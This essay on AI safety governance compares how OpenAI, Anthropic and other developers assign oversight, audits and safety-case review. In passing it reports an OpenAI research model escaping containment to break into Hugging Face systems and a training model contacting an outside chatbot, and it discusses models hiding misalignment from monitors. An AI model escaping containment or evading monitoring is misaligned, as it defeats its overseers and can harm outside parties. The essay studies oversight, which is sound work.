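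Employees who want to complain about how OpenAI oversees safety have no obvious single person to write to. When OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in 2026, they addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, telling all three that they held "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer would at least have been an obvious addressee.

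In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors". Altman had promised "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported narrower access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The restrictions affect both checks on procedure and judgements about whether safeguards are enough. A reviewer can compare documents with a checklist without reading Slack, but might learn from internal messages that a team rushed a test or that an engineer doubted a result.

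### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on deployment, although it also covers some powerful systems that only the company's staff use. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated environment during a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not plan to release the model, so a review just before launch would not have covered it.

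OpenAI then extended its reviews to earlier stages. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release.

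The reviewers answer a different question at each stage. During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without an internet connection and monitors them rather than relying on them to behave well, so the main question is whether the containment holds. When staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily monitors could detect it if it didn't. A model is easier to monitor if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat.

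OpenAI tests more widely before public release, since some users will try to misuse the model. Outside organisations also test the most capable models, and staff re-examine the alerts from monitors during internal use. The final review can therefore use evidence of how the model behaved in real work, which laboratory tests cannot fully replace.

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may examine the decisions at each stage, and that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees them. "May" leaves some discretion, whereas the Preparedness Framework requires the SAG to review every deployment it covers. The earlier reviews could therefore depend more on the teams that run the training. The SAG can't block a model's release, but it has a say in whether OpenAI publishes an incident. Any employee can propose publication, and the SAG decides if people disagree.

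OpenAI also wants its reviewers to have better evidence. In September 2026 it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

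A safety case is more useful to an overseer than a folder of test results because its author has to state each claim and the evidence for it. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step. A safety case could also make responsibility more personal if each claim had a named author.

Some decisions are too urgent to wait for a committee. When OpenAI's monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, which OpenAI expects to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt therefore favours stopping, whereas leadership can go ahead with a release against advice. Compliance is also easy to check afterwards, because the alert and the pause both have a time.

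An incident that September suggests people are slower to respond than the technology. A model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work was stopped only after two and a half hours. The 30-minute rule may not have applied, since it covers only the most serious alerts. OpenAI has since built a central control system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so nearly all remaining delay would come from people deciding whether to give it.

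### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists accountability among the features that developers' policies share. By accountability it means internal and external oversight of how well a company carries out its policy. Companies arrange this oversight differently. The arrangements described below date from 2025 and may have changed since.

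Google DeepMind gave the work to committees. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, when a model reached an alert threshold, set below the level considered dangerous, corporate governance bodies had to review and approve the company's response plan. These included bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. A model that had reached a dangerous level of ability could become generally available only after the appropriate body found the safety case adequate.

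These councils could therefore approve or reject, whereas OpenAI's SAG can only recommend. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviewed how the company was implementing the framework, so it had a role in checking procedure as well as judging adequacy. But the framework named no individual officer and did not make clear which council would rule on a given model, so if a safeguard failed, it could be hard to establish which council had been responsible.

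Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from the same month, the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, made the final decision. Staff gave them the test results and a recommendation, which had to include an argument that the safeguards had reduced the risk far enough and that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Microsoft also placed the framework under its internal audit and board oversight. Its auditors can check procedure without having produced the assessment, somewhat like the third line in the three lines model. The executives are easier to identify than the members of a council, but a delegate who makes the decision may be much more junior.

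Meta was less specific about who made these decisions. Under its Frontier AI Framework, research and product teams reviewed the remaining risk, with help from reviewers in other disciplines as needed. A "leadership team" could then approve the release, ask for more testing or require stronger safeguards. Meta did not say who was on the team, so outsiders could not tell who was responsible for a release. The review that preceded the team's decision also included product teams, which had an interest in the launch.

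Amazon was more specific, requiring the team that tested a model to report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice-president for the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership approved the safeguards and reviewed their test results before deciding whether to release the model. Sending a bad result to three identifiable recipients makes it harder to hide. The chief security officer and legal counsel did not build the model, but the senior vice-president runs the team that did.

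xAI, which makes the Grok models, said it intended to designate "risk owners", each responsible for reducing the risk in a particular area. An owner for cyberattacks, say, would be personally responsible for that whole danger, which a committee member rarely is. But owning a risk is mostly first-line work. Because the owner builds the protections, they would be a poor choice to judge independently whether those protections were enough.

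| Post or body | Checks procedure | Judges adequacy | Decides or advises | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Head of Preparedness (officer) | No stated role | Prepares the evidence; the job listing also includes determining when more safeguards are needed | Advises | Safety Systems organisation |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group (committee) | Yes, with the safety organisation's leader | Yes | Advises on releases; decides which models the framework covers and disputes over publishing incidents | Company leadership, which appoints it |
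| OpenAI: legal and compliance reviewers (function) | Yes, under the legal framework | No stated role for individual models | Oversees updates to the legal framework | Not specified |
| OpenAI: chief executive or designee (officer) | No stated role | Accepts the remaining risk | Decides | Board |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee (board committee) | Can demand reports | Can review decisions | Can request delays; the board can reverse decisions | OpenAI Foundation board |
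| Google DeepMind: governance councils (committees, 2025) | AGI Safety Council reviews implementation | Yes | Decide | Not specified |
| Microsoft: executive officers or delegates (2025) | Internal audit does this | Yes | Decide | Board oversight |
| Meta: leadership team (unnamed group, 2025) | Not specified | Yes, after the teams' review | Decides | Not specified |
| Amazon: senior leadership (2025) | Not specified | Yes | Decides | Not specified |
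| xAI: risk owners (officers, 2025) | Not specified | Reduce the risk in their own area | Not specified | Not specified |

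## The case for officers who verify procedure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group both check whether procedure was followed and judge whether safeguards are enough. A company could have its officers do only the checking and leave the judging to someone else. Hardly anyone argues outright for that limit, but researchers have argued at length for independent checks of procedure, Anthropic has promised one every year, and lawmakers have made following a published framework a legal duty. The case for the limit is that finding out whether a company followed a procedure is much easier than finding out whether its safeguards were enough.

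### What a checker can establish

Many of the commitments in version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP come with a date or a number. A Risk Report must cover the company's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. When the policy requires outside reviewers, they must receive the report within a week of the board receiving it. If Anthropic decides that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. An accountant with no technical knowledge of AI could check all of this from dated records. The last rule has a weakness, because the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that decision, and the accountant can't tell whether it should have done so sooner.

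Simple checks can also catch serious failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' traffic lacked a safeguard for eleven months. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. The company had its Claude Sonnet 5 model read every human message from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

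It took judgement to work out how much harm the gap could have done, but not necessarily to find it. A filter is either on or off, and someone who regularly sent a forbidden test request through the contractors' system would probably have found out which within days. Even if an expert had spent those eleven months debating whether the filter was strong enough, it would have made no difference to traffic that never passed through it.

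Two people who check whether a procedure was followed should also get the same answer, which makes the finding hard to dismiss. If a reviewer tells the chief executive that the safeguards are too weak, the chief executive can reply that other experts disagree, and may be right. If the reviewer says that nobody ran a required test, the chief executive has to show that someone did. This works less well where the wording is vague, as it was for the placeholder tasks Anthropic replaced in 2024, but the company can make it more precise.

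Verifying procedure also makes the officer's own work easier to check. If an officer confirms that a team ran all ten required tests and an auditor later finds that it ran nine, the officer clearly made a mistake. An officer who judged the safeguards adequate is much harder to fault, even after an accident, because a reasonable judgement can turn out badly. Anthropic's officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it with the chief executive. Someone with all those powers could nearly always explain a lapse away, which would not be possible for an officer who only compared the company's conduct with a text written by others.

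A critic in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the 2024 forum discussion, thought that checks on procedure became more important as Anthropic's rules became more flexible. The critic accepted that exact safeguards are hard to specify in advance, but thought this made procedural checks "super important". For the biggest decisions, however, Anthropic's procedure was little more than the chief executive and the officer deciding. The critic wanted strong third-party auditing.

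### Reviews by outsiders

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe how such auditing could work. Several of them belong to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In a compliance review, an independent outsider assesses whether a company is following its own framework. The paper leaves reviews of adequacy to separate work.

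Supporters of compliance reviews expect them to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, partly because research on audits has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect one. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers. Rival developers would benefit too. Some companies, including OpenAI, take their competitors' behaviour into account when they decide how much risk is acceptable, so evidence that a rival keeps its promises could remove an excuse for breaking their own.

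A reviewer first has to make the framework measurable. One way is to break each commitment into controls, which are specific measures that either exist or don't. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release. The controls could include naming two team members to monitor it, reviewing the threat model every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and marks each one yes or no.

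Another method grades how mature a process is on five levels. A company that has committed to forecasting when its models will reach capability thresholds is at the bottom level if it makes few or no forecasts. At the third level, often the target, it forecasts consistently and uses the results in decisions. At the top level, its forecasts are as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. A reviewer grading at that level judges the quality of the forecasts, which is close to judging adequacy, and the paper suggests that this method probably goes beyond a compliance review.

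The paper proposes three levels of ambition, which companies can mix. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with experts in several fields |
| Evidence | High-level material such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal reports, process documents and staff interviews | Also day-to-day communications, system logs and tests of models |
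| Standard | The framework's own wording | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That the review happened | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company is breaking its rules | No delay | Delays some work until it complies in a few key areas | Delays some work until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

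A minimalist review would give outsiders little reason for confidence. A reviewer who saw only organisation charts and minutes would almost certainly have missed the contractors' unfiltered chats. In a comprehensive review, the reviewer could inspect monitoring systems and run tests, and would have had a fair chance of finding them.

That reviewer would need technical help, though, because some procedures take expertise to check. Anyone can read a dated signature, but confirming that a filter runs on every route into a model requires knowing what the routes are. In the paper's ratings, the Big Four score high on compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, and AI evaluation firms score the reverse. None of the six kinds of firm it compares is strong on both, so the paper suggests combining them.

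Reviews can also mislead. Auditors have a reason to be lenient with large clients they want to keep, and more reason if their firm sells the developer other services. Employees may hold back if they fear retaliation, or if a bad finding could delay a release that would raise the value of their shares. Access also creates security risks. During a compliance review of cloud security, an Amazon Web Services insider spotted a weakness and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. If a company's commitments are vague enough to cover almost any behaviour, the review becomes what the paper calls a box-ticking exercise. It recommends that companies replace "may" with "if this happens, we will do that".

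Homewood and colleagues mention the Responsible Scaling Officer as an example of the dedicated staff in a company's compliance management system, which also includes training, reporting hotlines and disciplinary measures. They don't argue that the officer should stop judging safeguards.

### Anthropic's annual review

Anthropic gives no reason in its policy for limiting the annual outside review to procedure, but it has other outside experts review the substance of some Risk Reports. They comment on the strength of the reasoning and on whether they disagree with the conclusions. An audit firm could therefore do the annual review.

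Homewood and colleagues reported in May 2025 that Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 had committed to compliance reviews. At least one review should therefore have taken place by now, but no result appears to be public. Anthropic's page of updates to the policy, which runs to late May 2026, lists a 2024 review the company did of its own compliance but no findings from an outside reviewer. AIWI, the whistleblowing campaign, mentions that Anthropic gave some information about its internal reporting channel in an "RSP review with METR", but doesn't say what else that review covered or found.

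Anthropic's policy doesn't commit it to publishing the results, so it hasn't broken a promise by keeping them private. The policy does commit the company to asking the experts who review Risk Reports for public comments. But the secrecy removes much of the benefit of a review. The board may well have learned something, while customers, competitors and the public still depend on the company's word. Even under the minimalist option above, they would at least know that a review had happened.

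### What the laws ask for

Checking a company against its own document is most developed in law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state can win a case by showing that a developer didn't follow its own framework, without proving that a safeguard was too weak.

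SB 53 mentions adequacy but leaves the judgement to the developer. A framework has to describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It also has to describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry out these processes, but developers don't have to give the job to a named officer. Anthropic endorsed the law and praised it for preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures. It argued that putting such practices into law prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition intensifies.

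New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law. According to Lawfare, both laws apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least about $500 million. Some startups dispute that this spares them the burden. In both states, the regulator's job is mostly to hold developers to their own safety frameworks, which is narrower than judging whether their safeguards are enough.

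The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Homewood and colleagues note that a draft recommended that companies assess whether they would adhere to their frameworks. Under the final version, signatories assess their adherence at least once a year, and also whether the framework is still adequate. The code is also more specific about who is responsible. A member of senior management who does not run research or product development has to support and monitor the work on risk, and someone such as the head of internal audit has to provide assurance. This closely resembles the three lines model, and it assigns responsibility for both questions.

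Together these laws support the view that outsiders should enforce procedure, but they don't suggest that a company can do without someone who judges safeguards. Anthropic no longer thinks transparency is enough. According to Quartz (2026), it asked Congress in June for mandatory independent safety testing of the most powerful models and for legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases. An official with that authority would have to decide whether a model was safe enough, and couldn't do so just by checking filing dates.

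### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic responded to SB 53 with a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control over them. It explains how the company tests models for these dangers, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

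The RSP continues alongside it as a voluntary policy. Anthropic wants the RSP to reflect what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. In version 3.4, Anthropic adds that it wants to keep the policy focused on the most serious risks rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation. The RSP also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, whereas SB 53 sets specific thresholds of death and damage.

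The way the law works is probably another reason. If the state can penalise a company for departing from its published framework, the company will want that framework to contain only what it is sure it can do. Anthropic's voluntary policy includes a roadmap of ambitious safety goals, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments. If those goals were in a legally enforceable document, missing any of them could be a violation. Keeping them separate lets the company set more ambitious public goals, but it makes the enforceable document more cautious.

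Nathan Calvin, an advocate who scrutinises frontier AI companies, objects to that trade-off. In a list of nine complaints that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin says that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its safety policy with a weaker compliance framework, which has no binding provisions on internal deployments. He also says that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. If both points are right, the document that the state can enforce binds the company least in an area where its use of AI is growing quickly. California's law requires a developer to describe how it manages the risks of internal use, but a company can do so without promising much.

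In a long reply to Calvin, Dario Amodei defended both the compliance framework and the rewriting of the RSP as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary. He also pointed out that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that became law.

Flexibility is a reasonable defence of the RSP, which Anthropic revises as its understanding of the risks changes. It is a weaker defence of the compliance framework, which is useful to outsiders because the company can't easily depart from it. Anthropic could keep the details of its internal testing flexible and still bind itself to, say, a review before staff start using a new model. Amodei's record on SB 53 shows he was willing to accept legal duties, but it doesn't address Calvin's point about internal use.

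Anthropic is also building a department to check compliance. Its job listing for a *Compliance Governance & Oversight Lead* describes an Integrity & Compliance function that covers privacy, regulation, corporate compliance, and governance and oversight. The lead tests whether controls are "operating as intended", tracks problems until someone fixes them, and reports on the programme to the company's leadership and internal audit. Applicants need substantial experience in compliance, risk or audit, but exposure to AI-specific compliance is only preferred. So Anthropic evidently agrees that people without a developer's expertise can do much of this work.

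The listing does not mention the RSP, the Responsible Scaling Officer or model safeguards, and it describes the function as "being built from the ground up". Anthropic therefore seems to have separate checkers for its legal and corporate duties and for its voluntary policy. It could plausibly ask the compliance department to verify the RSP's deadlines, reports and approvals too. The officer would then have more time to judge safeguards, and someone else would check the officer's paperwork.

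### When a company follows weak rules perfectly

The main objection to the procedural view is that a company can follow a weak framework perfectly and still be dangerous. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the problem is letting companies write their own safety rules and judge their own performance, because competition pushes them to weaken the rules. An officer who checks only compliance does not protect against this, since weaker rules are easier to follow.

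In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard required it to stop. The standard had explicitly excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but by Anthropic's own account, a revised footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Later that month the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. An officer checking the model's security that week would have used the easier standard and could honestly have passed the model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* makes a related complaint that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises by releasing the model.

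Weak evidence can also pass a procedural check. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. But METR based this partly on what it had learned since the model's release, including from its own tests, and found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish the conclusion. Someone checking procedure would have found a published report with the required sections and no reason to object. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, so the weak evidence did no harm, but a badly supported report on a more dangerous model would look just as complete.

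Defenders of procedural checks can reply that they never meant these checks to stand alone. Homewood and colleagues argue for compliance reviews while treating adequacy as a separate subject, and the critic on LessWrong wanted an auditor because the decisions had become so discretionary. Anthropic's annual review and the American laws only put the procedural approach into practice by assigning someone to check procedure. None of these sources supports having no one judge whether the safeguards are enough.

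A strong framework that nobody follows offers no more protection than a weak one, which is one reason to verify procedure. Procedural checks also make a weak framework easier to criticise. Anthropic publishes its policy and records each change, so anyone could see that it had narrowed the security standard. If a trustworthy checker confirms that the company met the new standard, critics can concentrate on whether the standard is good enough. Without that confirmation, they also have to argue about whether the company complied, and after an accident nobody would know whether the rules had been too weak or staff had ignored them.

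That reply works best when a framework contains definite requirements, such as the fixed tests in Anthropic's 2023 policy. With a Risk Report, a checker can confirm only that staff wrote the argument, colleagues commented on it and two executives approved it. Those facts are worth knowing, but as frameworks move from fixed tests toward such reports, an officer who checks only procedure will learn less about whether a model is safe.

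## The case for officers who judge whether safeguards are enough

The argument for officers who judge is that somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are enough, and nobody can yet write a rule that would settle it in advance. Confirming that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, with both signatures, doesn't show whether the report is right. A senior person inside the company also sees the evidence early and has the authority to hold up a release. Anthropic made much of this case when it explained why it rewrote the RSP in February 2026.

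### Why Anthropic moved away from fixed thresholds

The first RSP made if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards once a model reached a fixed level of ability. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic reported that the "then" half had worked reasonably well. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. The "if" half caused more trouble, because models came close to the thresholds and tests couldn't settle whether they had passed them.

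Biological weapons were the clearest case. By early 2026 Claude passed most of the quick, easy biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model that answers questions about pathogens may still be little help to an amateur at a laboratory bench, so the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies finished, so an officer who waited for conclusive evidence would be judging an outdated model.

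Rules about how to test also became outdated. Anthropic's 2023 policy set aside 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities. The company dropped the figure a year later because new research can make specific methods obsolete. It also stopped asking the board to approve tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for that to be practical.

A rule can handle some of this uncertainty. Version 2 required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless the company could show otherwise, and in May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards while still unsure that it needed them. That works as long as the company can put the stricter safeguards in place, and Anthropic doubted that it could meet the next level alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

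### A reason not to find danger

Williams and Freund credit Holden Karnofsky with leading the development of version 3. Karnofsky helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy. His main complaint about the old version was that it distorted Anthropic's view of its own models.

The old policy would have required protection against state-backed thieves for any model that crossed the next thresholds, for biological weapons or automated research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would do so within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting releases so tightly that the effect would be similar. He also thought a pause by one company would do the public little good while its rivals carried on.

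Anyone at Anthropic who concluded that a model had crossed the line would therefore have done the company great harm for what looked like a small benefit. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable call.

This is the testimony of one insider defending a change he had pushed for since early 2025, and he points to no decision that went wrong. But the mechanism is plausible. Under a fixed threshold, someone still has to judge whether a model has crossed it, and one of the answers carries an enormous penalty.

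In version 3, Anthropic tried to separate describing a risk from the penalty for finding one. A Risk Report is supposed to describe how dangerous the models are, and Karnofsky expected staff to find it easier to be honest once a bad finding no longer forced a pause. Someone then has to read the report and decide what to do, so the officer's judgement becomes the main safeguard in the process.

The obvious worry is that finding a model dangerous now has fewer consequences, since an officer can still approve it if the benefits seem to justify the risk. Williams and Freund point out that a report that calls the risk unacceptably high but justifies release anyway won't provoke the reaction that a pause would have. The change also leaves some reasons to play down danger, since customers and regulators read the reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk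 Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Karnofsky still thinks fixed goals work when they are ambitious but achievable. Making Claude hard to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons was one such goal, and it got many busy teams to cooperate. The ASL-3 security goal did less well, partly because staff disagreed about what it meant. Some thought it required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not, and on that reading he believed Anthropic probably met the standard without some of its most laborious security work. Version 3 keeps public goals for building safeguards, in a document called the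 Frontier Safety Roadmap, and uses a written argument to assess whether the safeguards are enough.

### What it takes to weigh a safety argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that, at each threshold, every developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't lead to catastrophe, though Anthropic doesn't unconditionally promise to do so itself. The policy doesn't define "strong", and it concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment looks like. The officer therefore has to decide both how much support a conclusion needs and whether it has that support.

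Judging whether safeguards are enough starts with the conclusion and works back to what must be true for it to hold. In the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim. Staff test the models for misalignment, and they expect monitoring to catch most of the harm that a misaligned model might attempt. A model that was good at hiding could get past both the tests and the monitoring, so if the first claim is wrong, several others are weaker too.

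An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the officer takes "very unlikely" to mean a 2% chance that a model has severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance that the safeguards would then prevent a catastrophe. If such a model would certainly try to cause one, the risk is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, or 0.8%. If the models are better at hiding than Anthropic believes, the chance of missed misalignment might be 10%, and the safeguards might work only 30% of the time. The risk would then be 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07, or 7%.

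If the officer gives the second possibility a one in ten chance, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.07, or about 1.4%. That is nearly double the first figure, and almost half of it comes from the case the officer thought improbable. Anthropic uses words instead of percentages, which is reasonable when nobody can measure these probabilities, but an officer who merely finds each claim plausible could easily miss how much the overall risk depends on the first one.

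Safety arguments can also become outdated. Anthropic accepts that an early case against sabotage may be simple and rely heavily on what a model can't do. As models improve, it expects developers to add monitoring, limits on what AI systems can access inside the company, and evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive. An officer reading this year's report has to notice when a claim carried over from last year's is no longer true.

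The evidence needs the same scrutiny as the claims. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 inadequate. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and the framing was flawed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

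A careful clerk could have found the missing response, but the most serious gap was harder to see. Anthropic had considered whether the model could fully automate research, and had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed research up substantially well before that point. To find this omission, a reader had to think about how the danger might arise and notice that the argument didn't cover one of the ways. Checking every figure in the report would not have exposed it.

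METR accepted the report's conclusion largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. The officer who approved the report in February did not have that evidence. Officers are usually in this position, because a company decides whether to release a model when it knows least about how the model behaves in the world.

Finally, someone should look for flaws in the argument. Anthropic tried this in 2025, when an internal team and METR each reviewed its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic largely agreed with the reviews, but the people who wrote the report didn't endorse every concern. They believed more time and discussion would have resolved some of the disagreements, and they chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

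An officer will often be in the same position, with a persuasive document, a list of objections and a launch date. The officer can suppose that each objection is correct and ask whether the conclusion still holds. Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 would have held despite the miscounted answer, but it might not have held despite the overlooked threat if the model had been more capable.

### Why the judge might have to be an insider

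Outside experts can assess an argument too, and METR did it well, but timing is part of the difficulty. Under version 3.4, when outside review is compulsory, reviewers receive a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic hopes that the review will eventually be finished before the board considers the report.

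Recent reviews have taken longer. Anthropic's August report described its models as they stood on July 15. METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after that date and its review of the automated research section 113 days after it. METR may well have told the company its views sooner, but neither published review could have informed the approval of the report.

Authority is the other difficulty, and Karnofsky's account of the filters against weapons misuse shows why. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update them as the products changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide whom to exempt, and make sure that partners selling Claude ran the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The Responsible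 Scaling Officer took part in many of the decisions and met regularly with the departments involved, so the officer, unlike an outside critic, is in a position to get a weak filter fixed.

This is better evidence that the officer is a useful coordinator than that the officer is a good judge. Someone who has spent a year getting the filters built will understand them better than any outsider, but may also find it harder to conclude that they don't work.

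Outsiders are also getting closer to the access that insiders have. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. The assessment supports the claim that the question needs judgement rather than a checklist, but weakens the claim that only an insider can supply that judgement.

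By Anthropic's own account, an internal officer is a stopgap until someone better placed can judge whether safeguards are enough. In version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic suggests that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate. For now, it proposes that standards bodies or auditors might review such arguments voluntarily.

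### One person with too many roles

The case for letting an officer judge whether safeguards are enough is harder to accept when that officer also has many related powers. Anthropic's officer proposes changes to the rules, interprets them, approves releases under them and can receive complaints about breaches.

Suppose tests suggest that a new model may have crossed a threshold whose wording is unclear. The officer decides that it hasn't and approves the release. An employee then complains that the officer read the wording too generously. A complaint about the officer's conduct must go to at least one board member, so a director would probably hear of it, but the model could already be on sale by then. If the dispute continues, the officer and the chief executive can propose new wording that matches the original decision. Under the rules, the board in most cases gets involved only afterwards,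 and nobody independent has to settle what the threshold means before the release.

There are good reasons to combine some of these roles. The person who applies a rule every week is likely to be the first to learn that it doesn't work, and a report of a missing filter should reach someone who can switch it on. Combining them becomes a problem when a dispute is about the officer's own judgement.

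Joint approval is the first protection. The officer cannot approve a Risk Report alone, and the board must agree to any change in the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This guards against one careless or stubborn officer, but it does much less to prevent a mistake that the officer and the chief executive are both inclined to make, such as too much optimism about a model the company has spent a year building. Joint approval also does not cover interpretation of the policy, which version 3.4 leaves to the officer alone.

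Anthropic also shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Some of them will have run the tests or built the safeguards, so they are well placed to spot a claim that doesn't match what they saw. The company expects employees to speak up if the public version leaves out too much, and it has promised that no non-disparagement agreement will stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But these employees receive the final report, so unless Anthropic consulted them on the draft, their objections arrive after the decision. An employee whose objection relies on confidential evidence also might not be free to publish it.

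Publication exposes the officer's reasoning to people with no stake in the company. This had some effect in the spring, when METR criticised the February report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. However, Anthropic controls much of what outsiders can publish about its confidential evidence. In the October assessment of research acceleration, METR could freely state its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know how much of the assessment they are taking on trust.

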